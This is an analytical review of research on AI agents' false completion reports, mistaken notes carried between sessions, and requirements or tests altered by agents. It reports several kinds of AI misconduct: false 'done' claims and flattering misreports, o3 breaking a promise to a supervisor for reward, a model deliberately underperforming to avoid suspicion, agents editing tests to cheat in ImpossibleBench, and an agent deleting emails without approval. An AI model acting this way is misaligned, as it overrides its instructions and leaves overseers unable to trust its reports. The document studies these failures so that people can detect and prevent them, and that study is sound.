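An agent's claim that it completed a step is weak evidence of success, because agents make that claim in 73 percent of successful steps and 52 percent of failed ones. The claim is about 1.4 times as likely after a success, so it raises a 50 percent chance of success to 58 percent. If agents made it in only 10 percent of failed steps, it would raise that chance to 88 percent.

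The benchmark's overall results agree with this calculation. Across all models, 65 percent of steps failed, so the starting chance of success was 35 percent. The formula raises that chance to 43 percent after a "done" report. Zeng and colleagues found that 57 percent of the steps with such a report failed, which means 43 percent succeeded.

Any other ending, such as a report that names a problem or no report at all, is evidence of failure. It occurred in 27 percent of passed steps and 48 percent of failed ones. If a step had a 50 percent chance of having passed, such an ending would lower that chance to 36 percent.

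Some models' reports are more informative. Opus 5.5 passed 57 percent of all steps and 74 percent of those it reported as complete without naming a shortcoming. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 14 and 18 percent. By the same method, if a step had a 50 percent chance of having passed, such a report from Opus 5.5 would raise that chance to about 68 percent, and one from Grok 4.7 would raise it to about 57 percent.

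The outcome of the previous step was a much better predictor of whether a step would pass. Agents passed 70.2 percent of steps that followed a passed step and 14.1 percent of those that followed a failed one. But an agent resuming work usually doesn't know whether the previous step really passed, and may have only the earlier agent's claim that it did.

These numbers should not be applied directly to an ordinary feature list, because a benchmark step is several hours of difficult work, while a list entry may describe a single button. Agents probably succeed more often on such small features and may also be better at recognizing their failures. The formula still applies, but it requires rates measured on features like those in the list.

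### Reports to users and notes for later sessions

Most of this evidence concerns what agents tell people. Tang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues studied what agents told developers in conversation. *AgentSWE* covers the builders' final reports and the outcomes reported by the agents they delivered. Zeng and colleagues classified the agent's last message in each step. Most of their tasks also asked the agent to keep a handoff note in the project's files, but the 52 and 73 percent figures do not cover those notes. Only Anthropic's observations directly concern marks in a progress record that later sessions would read, and Anthropic gives no counts.

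The rates for notes could be higher or lower. An agent may write both its closing message and its handoff note from the same mistaken view of the work, making both wrong. But a handoff note has more room for details, so an agent might list a problem there that it leaves out of a short message to the user. A feature list that records only "true" or "false" for each feature has less room for them.

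Tang and colleagues found that problems tend to continue from one session to the next. When a session contained any kind of misalignment between developer and agent, the next session in the same repository also had some 51.9 percent of the time, compared with 33.6 percent after sessions without any. False notes could contribute, but so could a difficult codebase or a demanding developer. Yang and colleagues leave to future research whether false claims spread when one agent hands work to another.

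One of their cases involves a file that later sessions could read. The agent that miscounted the to-do items corrected STATE.md, the correction went into a pull request, and the user then downloaded the updated main branch.

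## Why agents report unfinished work as finished

Agents seldom make these reports because they ran out of time. In the Multi-step SWE benchmark, only 12 percent of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed step left between 77 and 93 minutes unused. Zeng and colleagues also found that when a model passed a step in some attempts and failed it in others, the passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long. The agents mostly stopped because they judged the work complete, or good enough to hand over.

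Researchers and engineers have attributed false completion claims to weak tests, agents' leniency in judging their own work, a habit of wrapping up near the context limit, and training that rewards the appearance of success. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same report.

### Tests that repeat the agent's mistake

Agents in Multi-step SWE typically stopped once the public tests, or tests they had written themselves, passed. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 was building a program that works out page layouts from CSS, the language for styling web pages. The program passed every public test but gave the wrong size to floats, which are elements, such as pictures, that sit at one side while text flows around them. Only 2 public tests covered float layout, compared with 22 of the hidden tests used for grading.

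More tests by the same agent would not necessarily have exposed the error. An agent that misreads the rule for a float's width will write code that follows the misreading and then a test that expects the same wrong width, so the test passes. In another run, Qwen 3.8 Max was building a mail system and had the official specification of the command for moving messages, but it reversed the order of the command's arguments to match an incorrect test it had written.

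Successful runs of the same steps tended to check the work against something the agent had not written. On a task about TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, Claude Opus 5.5 built an existing conformance suite called BoGo and fixed the bugs it exposed. A failing run by Gemini 4 Argon tested only against OpenSSL, a widely used TLS program. The agent had not written OpenSSL either, so an independent check was not enough by itself. A suite designed to find errors probably covers many situations that never arise when two programs connect to each other.

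Agents also run checks that are too shallow to show whether the result is right. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several devices, found that agents often confirmed only that a file existed or that a command had returned successfully. They did not reopen the file, so missing spreadsheet fields and wrongly nested data went unnoticed. In other failures, a requirement never entered the agent's plan or dropped out of it during a long run, so checking the work against the plan would not reveal the omission.

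Weak tests explain the float case well, since every public test supported the agent's view. They don't explain why agents sometimes dismiss evidence they have already seen. In a task on software for 3D scan data, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got NaN ("not a number") where the documentation specified 0. It accepted the result because the previous release's code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. In a Python upgrade, a type checker (a tool that looks for mismatched kinds of data) flagged 11 methods, but Fable 5.1 judged them acceptable. Zeng and colleagues found that many failed sessions contained evidence of the defect.

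### Lenient judgment

Rajasekaran, writing for Anthropic about harness design, describes the same habit in an agent whose only job was to find faults. In early runs, Claude identified real problems in an application, then talked itself into dismissing them as minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran had to read the agent's logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its verdicts seemed reasonable.

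These are an engineer's observations from a small number of builds, and they give no rate. They suggest that authorship doesn't fully explain the leniency, because this agent was judging another agent's code. Rajasekaran thought that language models were generally inclined to be generous towards language model output. Still, it was much easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

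*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring the problem by having two coding agents control simulated robot arms and decide for themselves when each task was complete. Claude Code, running Opus 5.5, declared completion in 82.1 percent of its failed episodes, and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, did so in 70.9 percent. The researchers gave a fresh model only the final camera images that the agent had already received. This model recognized the failure in 70.2 percent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 percent of Codex's. For Codex's claims, the fresh model was also GPT-6 Astra.

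GPT-6 Astra could therefore usually see the failure when it started with an empty context, but had missed or ignored it while doing the task. This doesn't prove that the agent favored its own work, because it had a long history of plans and actions in its context, whereas the judge had only the images and a single question. Some of the apparent leniency may also be a failure to check, since 69.7 percent of Claude Code's false claims and 92.1 percent of Codex's were made without another observation.

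*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) reports a small pilot study of an agent's claims about results it could not see. The agent repeatedly edited a website to increase signups. A separate program, isolated from the agent, simulated visitors and counted signups, so the agent could not read or alter the count. The researchers tested three ways of deciding which edits to keep, with three runs of each and six attempts per run. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 attempts, but 56 percent of them left signups unchanged or lower.

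In one run, for example, the agent removed steps from the signup process and wrote a clearer landing page, which raised signups from 33 to 104 in three attempts. It then added a customer endorsement, an email field and a testimonial. All three are conventional marketing practice, but each lowered signups, which ended at 91. The agent described all six edits as improvements.

The figure of 54 out of 54 is less striking than it sounds, because the agent was asked to raise signups and presumably would not have made an edit that it expected to lower them. Its claims were predictions, which it could not test because it did not have the signup count. A stronger model acting as a critical judge, also without the count, accepted 40 percent of the edits that failed to help. It also rejected 37.5 percent of the edits that did help, an error that leniency alone would not produce.

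Park and Choi then gave the agent a task with five requirements that anyone could check by reading the files. The separate judge now made no mistakes, while the setup that relied on the agent's own verdict accepted every edit, half of which achieved nothing. Park and Choi conclude that self-assessment fails even when the evidence is easy to see. But that setup accepted any edit that came with a rationale and never required the agent to check the five requirements. The useless edits were mostly polish after the agent had met all five. The result shows that the agent's claim alone carries little information, but not that the agent would have failed if asked to check.

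### Wrapping up near the context limit

Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early, a habit Anthropic called "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix this, because the same agent continued and could still act as if it were running out of space. Context resets did fix it, but they used more tokens, added delays and made the harness more complicated. They also made the work depend more on the handoff note, which had to contain everything the next agent needed.

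Anthropic reported that the habit was gone when it ran Opus 4.5 in the same harness, and that the resets were "dead weight". Rajasekaran wrote only that the habit was largely gone. Neither article gives a rate for either model. If the habit did disappear between models, a limited context window cannot have been enough to cause it, and something about Sonnet 4.5 must have contributed.

Developers won't notice that such a fix now only adds overhead unless they retest the harness with the new model. Rajasekaran first tried to simplify the harness drastically, but could not reproduce its performance or tell which parts mattered. Removing one component at a time worked better. With Opus 4.6, he dropped the rule that divided the work into separate sprints, but kept the planner and the evaluator because both still helped.

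Wrapping up early explains why work remains unfinished, but not why the agent calls it finished. An agent that expects to run out of context space could stop and list what remains. Opus 4.5 didn't have this habit, but it still produced the video game program whose characters ignored the player's input.

### What training rewards

Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a grader scores the results. Training then makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A simple calculation shows how this could favor false reports. Suppose the grader gives 1 point for work it accepts as complete and nothing for an admission of failure. If p is the chance that the work really is complete, and q is the chance that the grader accepts incomplete work when the agent calls it done, the expected score for claiming completion is:

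`p + (1 − p)q`

With p at 0.3 and q at 0.2, the claim earns 0.44 points on average and the admission earns none. The developer could give points for admitting failure, but an agent might then give up on a task it could have completed with more effort. To reward accurate reports, the grader has to determine what state the work is in, and that is often the hard part.

The incentive is weaker if the grader only runs hidden tests and ignores the report. A false "done" then scores no higher than an honest account, so training doesn't directly encourage it, but doesn't discourage it either. The risk is greater when another language model reads the report as part of the grading. Advani found that such judges treated confident closing messages as evidence of completion, and longer, more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success. Those judges assessed finished runs and weren't used for training,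 but if developers used similar judges in training, a confident tone could raise an agent's score whether or not the work was done.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether a model's honesty depends on what it thinks the grader wants. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents, such as memos and articles. In one set, the grader rewarded task completion at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

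Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could keep the promise or break it to complete the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

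The documents made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. In one late transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the model made the promise and broke it after considering whether to admit that it could not complete the task. It reasoned that if it admitted this, the unit tests would fail, and that its responses are usually "graded on whether we call done with correct message and tests pass".

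This experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make honesty depend on the expected reward. It is only indirect evidence about progress records, because the model lied about how it would do the work, not about whether the work was finished. The versions of o3 also lacked the safety training that released models normally receive. The experiment therefore cannot show how many false completion claims in ordinary use arise this way.

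### Error or deception

The float case is an example of an honest error, because the agent's program had passed every public test and no known result contradicted its report. Many of the false reports that Yang and colleagues collected also described real edits and real passing checks, and an agent that set out to deceive would not need to do so much of the work.

Models can clearly mislead people knowingly, at least in some settings, and the best evidence of this is in their reasoning. The late version of o3 planned to break its promise before making it. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In the *Trilemma* experiment, about half of the agents that made false claims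 had acknowledged the problem in their reasoning.

An agent's behavior often fits more than one explanation. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that act in simulated environments, found that some reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation, or they may have reported success by default to end the episode, whatever the evidence. An agent that reports success by default may have no belief about whether the task is complete, so neither "mistake" nor "lie" describes its report well.

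The same study also found the opposite failure. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, achieved the goal in 399 episodes but did not report it in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around instead. A deceptive agent would have no obvious reason to do this. For at least some models, knowing when to report seems to be a separate skill from doing the task.

An experiment could separate these explanations by changing the evidence an agent sees and the reward it expects, one at a time. If agents report falsely because they misjudge the work, clearer evidence should make their reports more accurate. If they do so to earn a reward, changing what they expect to be rewarded for should have more effect. The robot images suggest misjudgment or inattention, and the o3 experiment shows that rewards can matter, but neither study varied both evidence and reward for the same completion claims.

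In ordinary coding work, most false reports seem more likely to come from error and carelessness than from deception. Cases where an agent sees a defect and argues it away are harder to classify, because the agent may end up believing its own excuse. Mistaken and deceptive agents leave the same entry in a feature list, but deception is harder to check for. A mistaken agent can usually say truthfully which tests it ran, which lets a reader spot the gap, while a deceptive agent could falsify that account as well.

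### Whether stronger models will solve the problem

There is a reasonable case that false completion claims will become rarer as models improve. Stopping work early largely disappeared between two Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that the model is less likely than previous models to falsely claim to have completed tasks. In Anthropic's test of an earlier model, Fable 5, 4.6 percent of its summaries of coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2 percent for Sonnet 4.6, according to the company blog Digital Applied (2026), which cites the June system card for Fable 5.

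Some comparisons between companies' models suggest the same thing. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a robotics benchmark, agents had to end each attempt by stating whether they had succeeded. The system that succeeded most often also reported the largest share of its failures. OpenAI's Astra succeeded in 55 of 75 attempts and reported 14 of its 20 failures. An Opus model succeeded in 37 attempts in one harness and reported 14 of its 38 failures. In another harness, it succeeded in 34 attempts and reported 12 of its 41 failures.

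But good results on one test do not reliably carry over to another. In RUIBench, GPT-6 Astra claimed completion in about 71 percent of its failures. Fable 5.1 named a specific problem in only 52 percent of its failed steps on Multi-step SWE, despite the progress Anthropic reports. According to the September system card, Fable 5.1 is also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often follows instructions to lie if it judges the harm to be low.

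More training could make matters worse, since the late version of o3 was far more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences than the early one. Agents don't necessarily report more accurately on easy tasks either. Advani found higher rates of false success on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after little exploration. People also tend to give better models harder work. Rajasekaran found that Opus 4.6 could handle many tasks without the separate evaluator they had previously needed, but the evaluator still helped with the parts at the edge of the model's ability.

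False reports will most likely become rarer on any fixed set of tasks without disappearing, and the remaining failures may be harder to recognize from what the agent writes. Bai and colleagues saw something like this when they gave Claude Code a better way to control the robot, with the model unchanged. When it chose one action at a time, it failed 38 of 90 episodes and declared 27 of those complete. When it could write short programs that observed the results and adjusted, it failed 22 and declared 19 of them complete. The number of false claims fell by almost a third, but the share of failures declared complete rose from 71 to 86 percent.

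## Mistaken beliefs written down as facts

An agent also records its beliefs about the project in its notes, such as why a bug occurs or how a tool behaves. Some of these beliefs start as a guess, a misread output or a single observation. If the agent doesn't record how it arrived at a belief, then in the next session it cannot tell a guess from an established fact.

In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent turned a possibility into a fact within a single session. It was trying to find out why an app played no sound. The app sent audio through a chain of components, and the last one, created by the command `createMediaStreamDestination()`, passed it to the player. The agent delegated part of the analysis and was told that this last component might not be receiving any audio. Its final report stated without qualification that the component produced a stream that "doesn't carry audio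 data", although nothing the agent had observed showed that the fault was there rather than elsewhere.

### Wrong observations, causes and rules

Three cases from the same study show different kinds of mistaken belief, which need different kinds of evidence to correct.

| Kind of belief | What the agent claimed | What would settle it | Where the error appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The project had 14 pending tasks; it had 10 | Counting the files again | A report and STATE.md |
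| Cause | One component made the audio silent | A test that changes only that component | A report |
| General rule | A tool never prints its closing message in dry-run mode | One dry run that prints the message | A report |

Of the three errors, only the wrong task count is known to have reached a file that later sessions could read. It was easy to correct because the to-do files were still there to count.

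The silent audio was harder to settle. The agent wrote a replacement for the playback code, and it built successfully, but a successful build says nothing about why the old version was silent. Later, bypassing the whole chain worked. That might look like confirmation, but it doesn't show which part of the chain was at fault:

`odds after = odds before × P(bypass works | last component at fault) / P(bypass works | another component at fault)`

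The bypass removes every component in the chain, so it should work in either case. Its probability of working is close to 1 in both cases, so the odds stay about the same. The agent would have learned more by replacing only the last component.

The third case involved Fractor, a tool that edits files automatically. The agent noticed that the message "Fractor is done!" was missing and said that Fractor does not print it in dry runs, which show the planned changes without making them. The user then showed the agent dry-run output that contained the message. This output disproved the agent's claim but did not explain why the message had been missing earlier. If the agent had written the claim in a memory file such as AGENTS.md, it could have dismissed a missing message as normal in later sessions, even when something had gone wrong.

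The counts of wrong causes and rules that Yang and colleagues reported are weak evidence of how often such errors enter notes, because the study covered reports on specific work and excluded stand-alone explanations of how a tool generally behaves. Many memory files contain such explanations.

### Pokémon and the cave that Claude had not cleared

Some of the best-documented cases outside coding come from public livestreams in 2025 of models playing old Pokémon games. The models are now outdated, but the streams showed how a false note could affect days of play.

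*Claude plays Pokemon* describes the harness in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet played Pokémon Red. A playthrough produced far more text than the model's 200,000-token context window could hold, so the harness had Claude summarize its recent progress at intervals. Claude also kept a knowledge base. According to the project's creator, the system prompt told Claude to rely on these memories over its own instincts, because its knowledge of the game from training often did more harm than good.

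To reach Cerulean City, the player has to get through a cave called Mt. Moon. If all the player's Pokémon faint, the player "blacks out" and wakes up at the last Pokémon Center they visited. After one such blackout, Claude wrongly concluded that it had woken up on the far side of the cave. The blog post *The blackout strategy* describes how Claude then added "cleared Mt. Moon" to its list of achieved goals. Whenever it found itself in the cave again, it assumed it had gone backwards, so it deliberately lost battles to get out. It wrote a strategy file for this and repeated the procedure at least eight times in a row.

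Claude treated each blackout as a success because it woke up at the Pokémon Center, as expected. But it would have woken up there whether or not it had cleared the cave, so this could not test the belief. Walking on through the cave would have, but Claude's strategy was to leave. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* reports that Claude also deleted all its notes on Mt. Moon after the blackout, which made it harder to find the way through later.

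The harness included a critic module meant to detect Claude's mistakes. At first it confirmed Claude's mistaken belief that it had cleared the cave. Viewers reported that the module later detected the loop, and Claude got through after almost three days. Engadget presented the deliberate fainting as one of Claude's more novel solutions, and out of context it looks resourceful.

### Gemini and "context poisoning"

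Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes similar behavior when Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue in a harness built by Joel Zhang, an independent developer. The harness replaced the record of actions with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries again every 1,000 turns. Gemini also kept a list of goals. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini reviewed the same context and tried to point out hallucinations.

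The report uses "context poisoning" for cases where misinformation about the game got into many parts of the context, including the goals and summaries. This could take a very long time to undo, and the model could keep pursuing impossible or irrelevant goals. In one example, it planned to walk in and out of a house to try to get a guard blocking the entrance to move.

Another mistake came from Gemini's training. In Pokémon Blue, the player has to give a thirsty guard a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called TEA, which does not exist in the original. Gemini confused the versions and spent many hours looking for the TEA.

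For a second run, the developer told Gemini to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. Several hallucinations from other Pokémon games did not recur, although according to the report, the instruction may also have kept the model from using helpful knowledge. The second run took 406.5 hours, compared with 813 for the first, but the second run also used a newer version of the model and a finished harness, so the shorter time can't be credited to the instruction alone.

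The instructions for both Claude and Gemini made sense as protection against muddled memories from training, but if a stored note is wrong and the model's general knowledge is right, telling the model to distrust that knowledge removes one way of noticing the conflict. A critic that reads the same poisoned context is also of limited help, and the Gemini report names its critic as one source of the fixations.

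Newer models have done better. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in 2026. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* describes it as more likely to change tactics when it seemed stuck, though it also abandoned dungeons it should have finished. It was also lucky to throw away, early on, an item that earlier versions had used to escape from caves, losing their progress each time.

*On getting unstuck*, a blog post written after that success, describes a version of Claude that mistook a pair of tables for elevator doors and announced it had found the elevator. The post's explanation is that Claude wrote down wild guesses and then accepted them as fact. This fits the Mt. Moon case well, but it came from Claude itself when the blogger asked about its failures. Nobody seems to have measured how often newer models make this mistake.

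### The contact list that did not exist

In AI Digest's AI Village project, agents from several companies work on shared goals. While the agents were organizing an event, OpenAI's o3 hallucinated a contact list of 93 people. The blog post *Why we need a machine sociology #4* quotes the project's team as saying that "sycophantic agreement" spread belief in the list to every agent and wasted more than eight hours. This explanation concerns agreement between agents, so the case is better evidence about shared beliefs than about notes.

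A belief that something exists is hard to disprove by searching, because it could always be in another folder. More specific claims are easier to check. *The best lack all conviction* recounts an episode in which Claude Opus 4.5 reported that it had responded to a named person's comment about AI "gullibility". Another agent looked for the comment on its own posts, could not find it, and counted the report as the fourth false completion of the day.

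Some invented facts may never have been beliefs. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes outreach emails in which agents made up endorsements and user numbers. The only reasoning one agent gave for its numbers was "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". It may have added them because a persuasive email needed them, without considering whether they were true. An agent that later found such a number in the sent mail would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

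### Facts that go stale

An agent can also record a fact correctly and keep relying on that record after the fact has changed. STALE, the benchmark by Chao and colleagues, tests whether models notice such changes without being told. Each of its 400 scenarios contains an old statement and a later one that undermines it without explicitly contradicting it. The researchers placed both statements among unrelated conversations, with up to 150,000 tokens in total, and asked three kinds of question about each scenario.

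The examples below concern the user who cycled to work and later broke a leg. The scores are for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models tested without a separate memory system. They are split between updates to the same fact, such as a new home city, and changes to other facts that affect the old one, such as the broken leg.

| Type of question | Example | Same fact updated | Related fact changed |
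|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly whether the old fact still holds | Does the user still commute by bicycle? | 92% | 69% |
| Assumes that the old fact holds | The user rides every day, so can you make a maintenance plan? | 30% | 14% |
| Depends on the change without mentioning it | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | 71% | 55% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 55.2 percent overall, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7 percent. Both models are from early 2026, so current models may score higher.

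The low scores in the middle row are the most relevant to progress records. Gemini usually recognized that a fact was out of date when asked about it, but often went along with requests that assumed it was still true. A handoff note can put an agent in the same position. If the next step is "finish the fix for the silent audio component", the supposed cause is already part of the task. STALE tests personal assistants, though, so coding agents might score differently.

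The scoring was also strict. To pass, a response had to show awareness of the changed situation, even though someone with a broken leg might still want a bicycle maintenance plan. A language model judged the responses and agreed with human judgments 95.8 percent of the time.

Adding a memory system did not necessarily help. One called LightMem retrieved the newer evidence for 77.5 percent of questions of the first two kinds, yet it still failed most of them. The failures began when it stored the new information. The old entry was among the three it retrieved for comparison in 60.5 percent of cases, but it marked only 3.3 percent of those old entries for an update. Both versions then stayed in memory.

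Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that checks whether related entries are still true when new information arrives. It raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. Scores were much lower when the agent had to apply a change unprompted, at 32 percent for updates to the same fact and 43 percent for changes to a related one.

A later system in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) scored 73.6 percent, up from its predecessor's 68.6 percent. Almost all of the gain came from questions that assumed the old fact or depended on the change without mentioning it. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) reports 52.0 percent for its own system, StateGraph, and between 3.1 and 6.2 percent for three common memory systems. It also reports 51.7 percent for CUPMem, well below the original result, so scores from different papers are not safe to compare.

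### Updates that get lost in an agent's own notes

In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) tested a setup closer to an agent working across sessions. The agent read one conversation at a time and rewrote a short set of notes after each. Then, using only the notes, it answered a question about a fact that had changed, such as where someone now lived. Patel compared this with giving the same model all the conversations at once. The 78 questions came from LongMemEval, an existing test of long-term memory.

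| Model | All conversations available | Own notes only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

GPT-5.4 could therefore usually work out the current fact from the conversations, but it sometimes failed to preserve that fact in its notes. Its 92 percent was also far above its 15.7 percent on STALE, where the histories were much longer and the changes were only implied.

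The notes in the main experiment could hold only 300 characters, much less than a typical progress file. Patel tested whether this limit explained the results by giving GPT-4.1 mini a longer history. With about 48 conversations instead of 2, accuracy on 25 questions fell from 68 to 28 percent, and it stayed at 28 percent when the limit was raised to about 7,150 characters. The extra space corrected four answers but made four others wrong. With only 25 questions, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. *Ground Truth First* (2026), a paper on evaluating agent memory, accepts that the result confirms a gap but describes it as one system's degradation curve.

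Many of the errors were omissions. When asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 answered that it had no information about Rachel, although her move to the suburbs was in the conversations. Such an omission is a memory failure but a fairly safe one, because an agent that knows it lacks a fact can look for it, while an agent that still has the old address has less reason to look. Because every question concerned a fact that had changed, the experiment doesn't show whether unchanged facts would have survived any better in such short notes.

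Patel also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to answer from the current value of a fact. In a single training run, the number of the 78 questions it answered correctly rose from 7 to 13. This suggests the skill is trainable, though the model still got more than 80 percent of the questions wrong.

Keeping the old value with a date does not always solve the problem. *Ground Truth First* compared a memory that stored dated versions of each fact with one that described the history in prose. The dated versions led to 72 correct answers out of 81 and the prose to 79. The dated versions did worse because they showed the model outdated values again.

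### Why a mistaken belief is harder to catch

An agent can usually test a false completion mark, for example by following the test steps in Anthropic's feature list. An entry such as "the audio fails because of the destination component" comes with no test, so the agent would have to design an experiment that separates this cause from other possible causes. If it has already found a workaround, it has little reason to do so.

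The wording of an entry may give no clue that it needs checking. In Nakayashiki's experiment, agents inherited one-line memories from earlier work. Each line was identical whether or not a newer record had withdrawn it. An agent could see the correction only by using one of a limited number of checks on that memory.

An agent acting on a mistaken belief can also remove the evidence against it, as Claude did when it deleted its notes on Mt. Moon. AI Hero's *Tips for AI coding with Ralph Wiggum* describes a developer who wanted tests for every command in a project, including some labelled "internal" that the developer used. An agent running in a Ralph loop decided that these were not meant for users and marked them for the coverage tool to ignore. The tool shows what code the tests have run, so its report would no longer have shown that these commands lacked tests. After three rounds, the agent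 reported that it was done with all user-facing commands.

Some mistaken beliefs are easier to correct. Recounting the to-do files took one directory listing, and a single dry run disproved the rule about Fractor. Warnings and prohibitions are harder to correct, because an agent that obeys them never takes the action that could prove them wrong. In Nakayashiki's example, an agent that follows the ban on discounts will not find out from experience whether the discount would work now.

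## Requirements changed or deleted in the agent's own notes

When a feature list falsely marks a feature as passing, a later agent can still test the requirement. An agent that doubts the "true" next to the New Chat feature can follow the five listed steps and find that the button does nothing. But if an earlier session deleted the step about finding the new conversation in the sidebar, an agent that carefully follows the remaining four may truthfully record a pass while the sidebar is still broken.

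More careful testing doesn't reveal that a requirement was altered, because the test is based on the altered version. To find the error, the agent needs the original wording, perhaps from the user's request or an old version of the list in git, and a reason to compare it with the current wording.

An agent can delete a requirement, weaken its wording, replace the goal with an easier one or edit a test to fit the code. It can also lose a requirement by accident when it repeatedly summarizes its own notes.

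### Deleted, weakened and replaced requirements

Both examples below are invented, but they follow the format of Anthropic's feature list.

| Change | Entry before | Entry after |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion (invented) | "User can export a conversation as a PDF." Steps: open a conversation; click Export; open the PDF; check that every message is there. Passes: false | No entry |
| Weakening (invented) | "Search finds messages in all conversations." Steps: search for a word that occurs only in an old conversation; confirm that the message appears; click it and confirm that the conversation opens. Passes: false | "User can search." Steps: type a word in the search box; confirm that a results panel opens. Passes: true |

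If 199 of 200 features pass, deleting the failing one turns the result into 199 out of 199. Anyone who remembers the original total can notice the deletion. Weakening a requirement is harder to spot because the number of entries stays the same and the new wording sounds reasonable by itself.

Replacing the goal affects the whole task. The Ralph loop agent that left internal commands out of the coverage report had narrowed its goal from testing every command to testing those it considered user-facing. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more harmful case. A user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until the user said so. When the context filled up, the model left that instruction out of its summary and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. Working from this summary, the agent deleted ten emails without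 approval.

Nobody seems to have published figures on how often agents delete or weaken entries in their own feature lists. The evidence is better for edited tests and for instructions that disappear from summaries.

### Anthropic's rules of November 2025

Anthropic dealt with the problem mainly through instructions. In its harness for the claude.ai clone, the coding agent was allowed to change only the `passes` field of an entry, not the description or steps. The prompt also included the sentence "It is unacceptable to remove or edit tests" (quoted in ZenML's *LLMOps database*) and gave the reason that this could lead to missing or buggy functionality. "Tests" presumably covers the feature list too, since *Autonomous Coding Agent Demo*, the guide to Anthropic's sample code for this set-up, calls the list's entries test cases.

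Anthropic chose JSON for the list after some experimentation, because the model was less likely to inappropriately change or overwrite a JSON file than one in Markdown, a simple format for text with headings and lists. Anthropic published no figures for this, so it is unclear how large the difference was or whether it holds for newer models. It may be because a model treats Markdown as prose to improve and JSON as data to leave alone. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), the write-up of a talk by two Anthropic employees, repeats the observation and adds that the format does not prevent destructive edits.

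The sample code restricts the agent's file operations to the project folder, which doesn't protect the feature list because it is in that folder. The original application specification is in a separate folder, with a copy in the project. Anyone who suspects that the list has changed can compare it with the original, although the specification may be too general to settle a dispute about one step of one feature.

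Other tools try to enforce the rule with software. Bernstein's *Feature contract* describes a feature list with a hash, a short code that changes whenever the text does, so an agent cannot add, remove or weaken an entry unnoticed. An agent may mark a feature as passing only when the check declared for it succeeds.

### Tests edited to fit the code

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents break a rule against editing tests. They took tasks from existing coding benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the correct answer is 2 but the altered test expects 3. The agent could read and edit the tests, but the main prompt told it to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. An agent could pass only by breaking its instructions, so Zhong and colleagues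 call the pass rate the cheating rate.

On tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real GitHub issues, GPT-5 cheated 76 percent of the time when one expected value in the tests was wrong and 54 percent of the time when two checks contradicted each other. On the contradictory tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited tests in more than 79 percent of their successful cheats. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as writing code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected result.

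Zhong and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce cheating on the contradictory tasks:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | Short programming problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter prompt | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
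| Option to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

On the short problems, even the loosest prompt contained "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS", so the additional advice about what to do with a flawed test was apparently what helped GPT-5. The stricter wording made much less difference on the more realistic tasks, so there is reason to doubt that Anthropic's strongly worded rule is enough by itself. Making the tests read-only worked well for Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing them, but did not stop other forms of cheating. Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating, but agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

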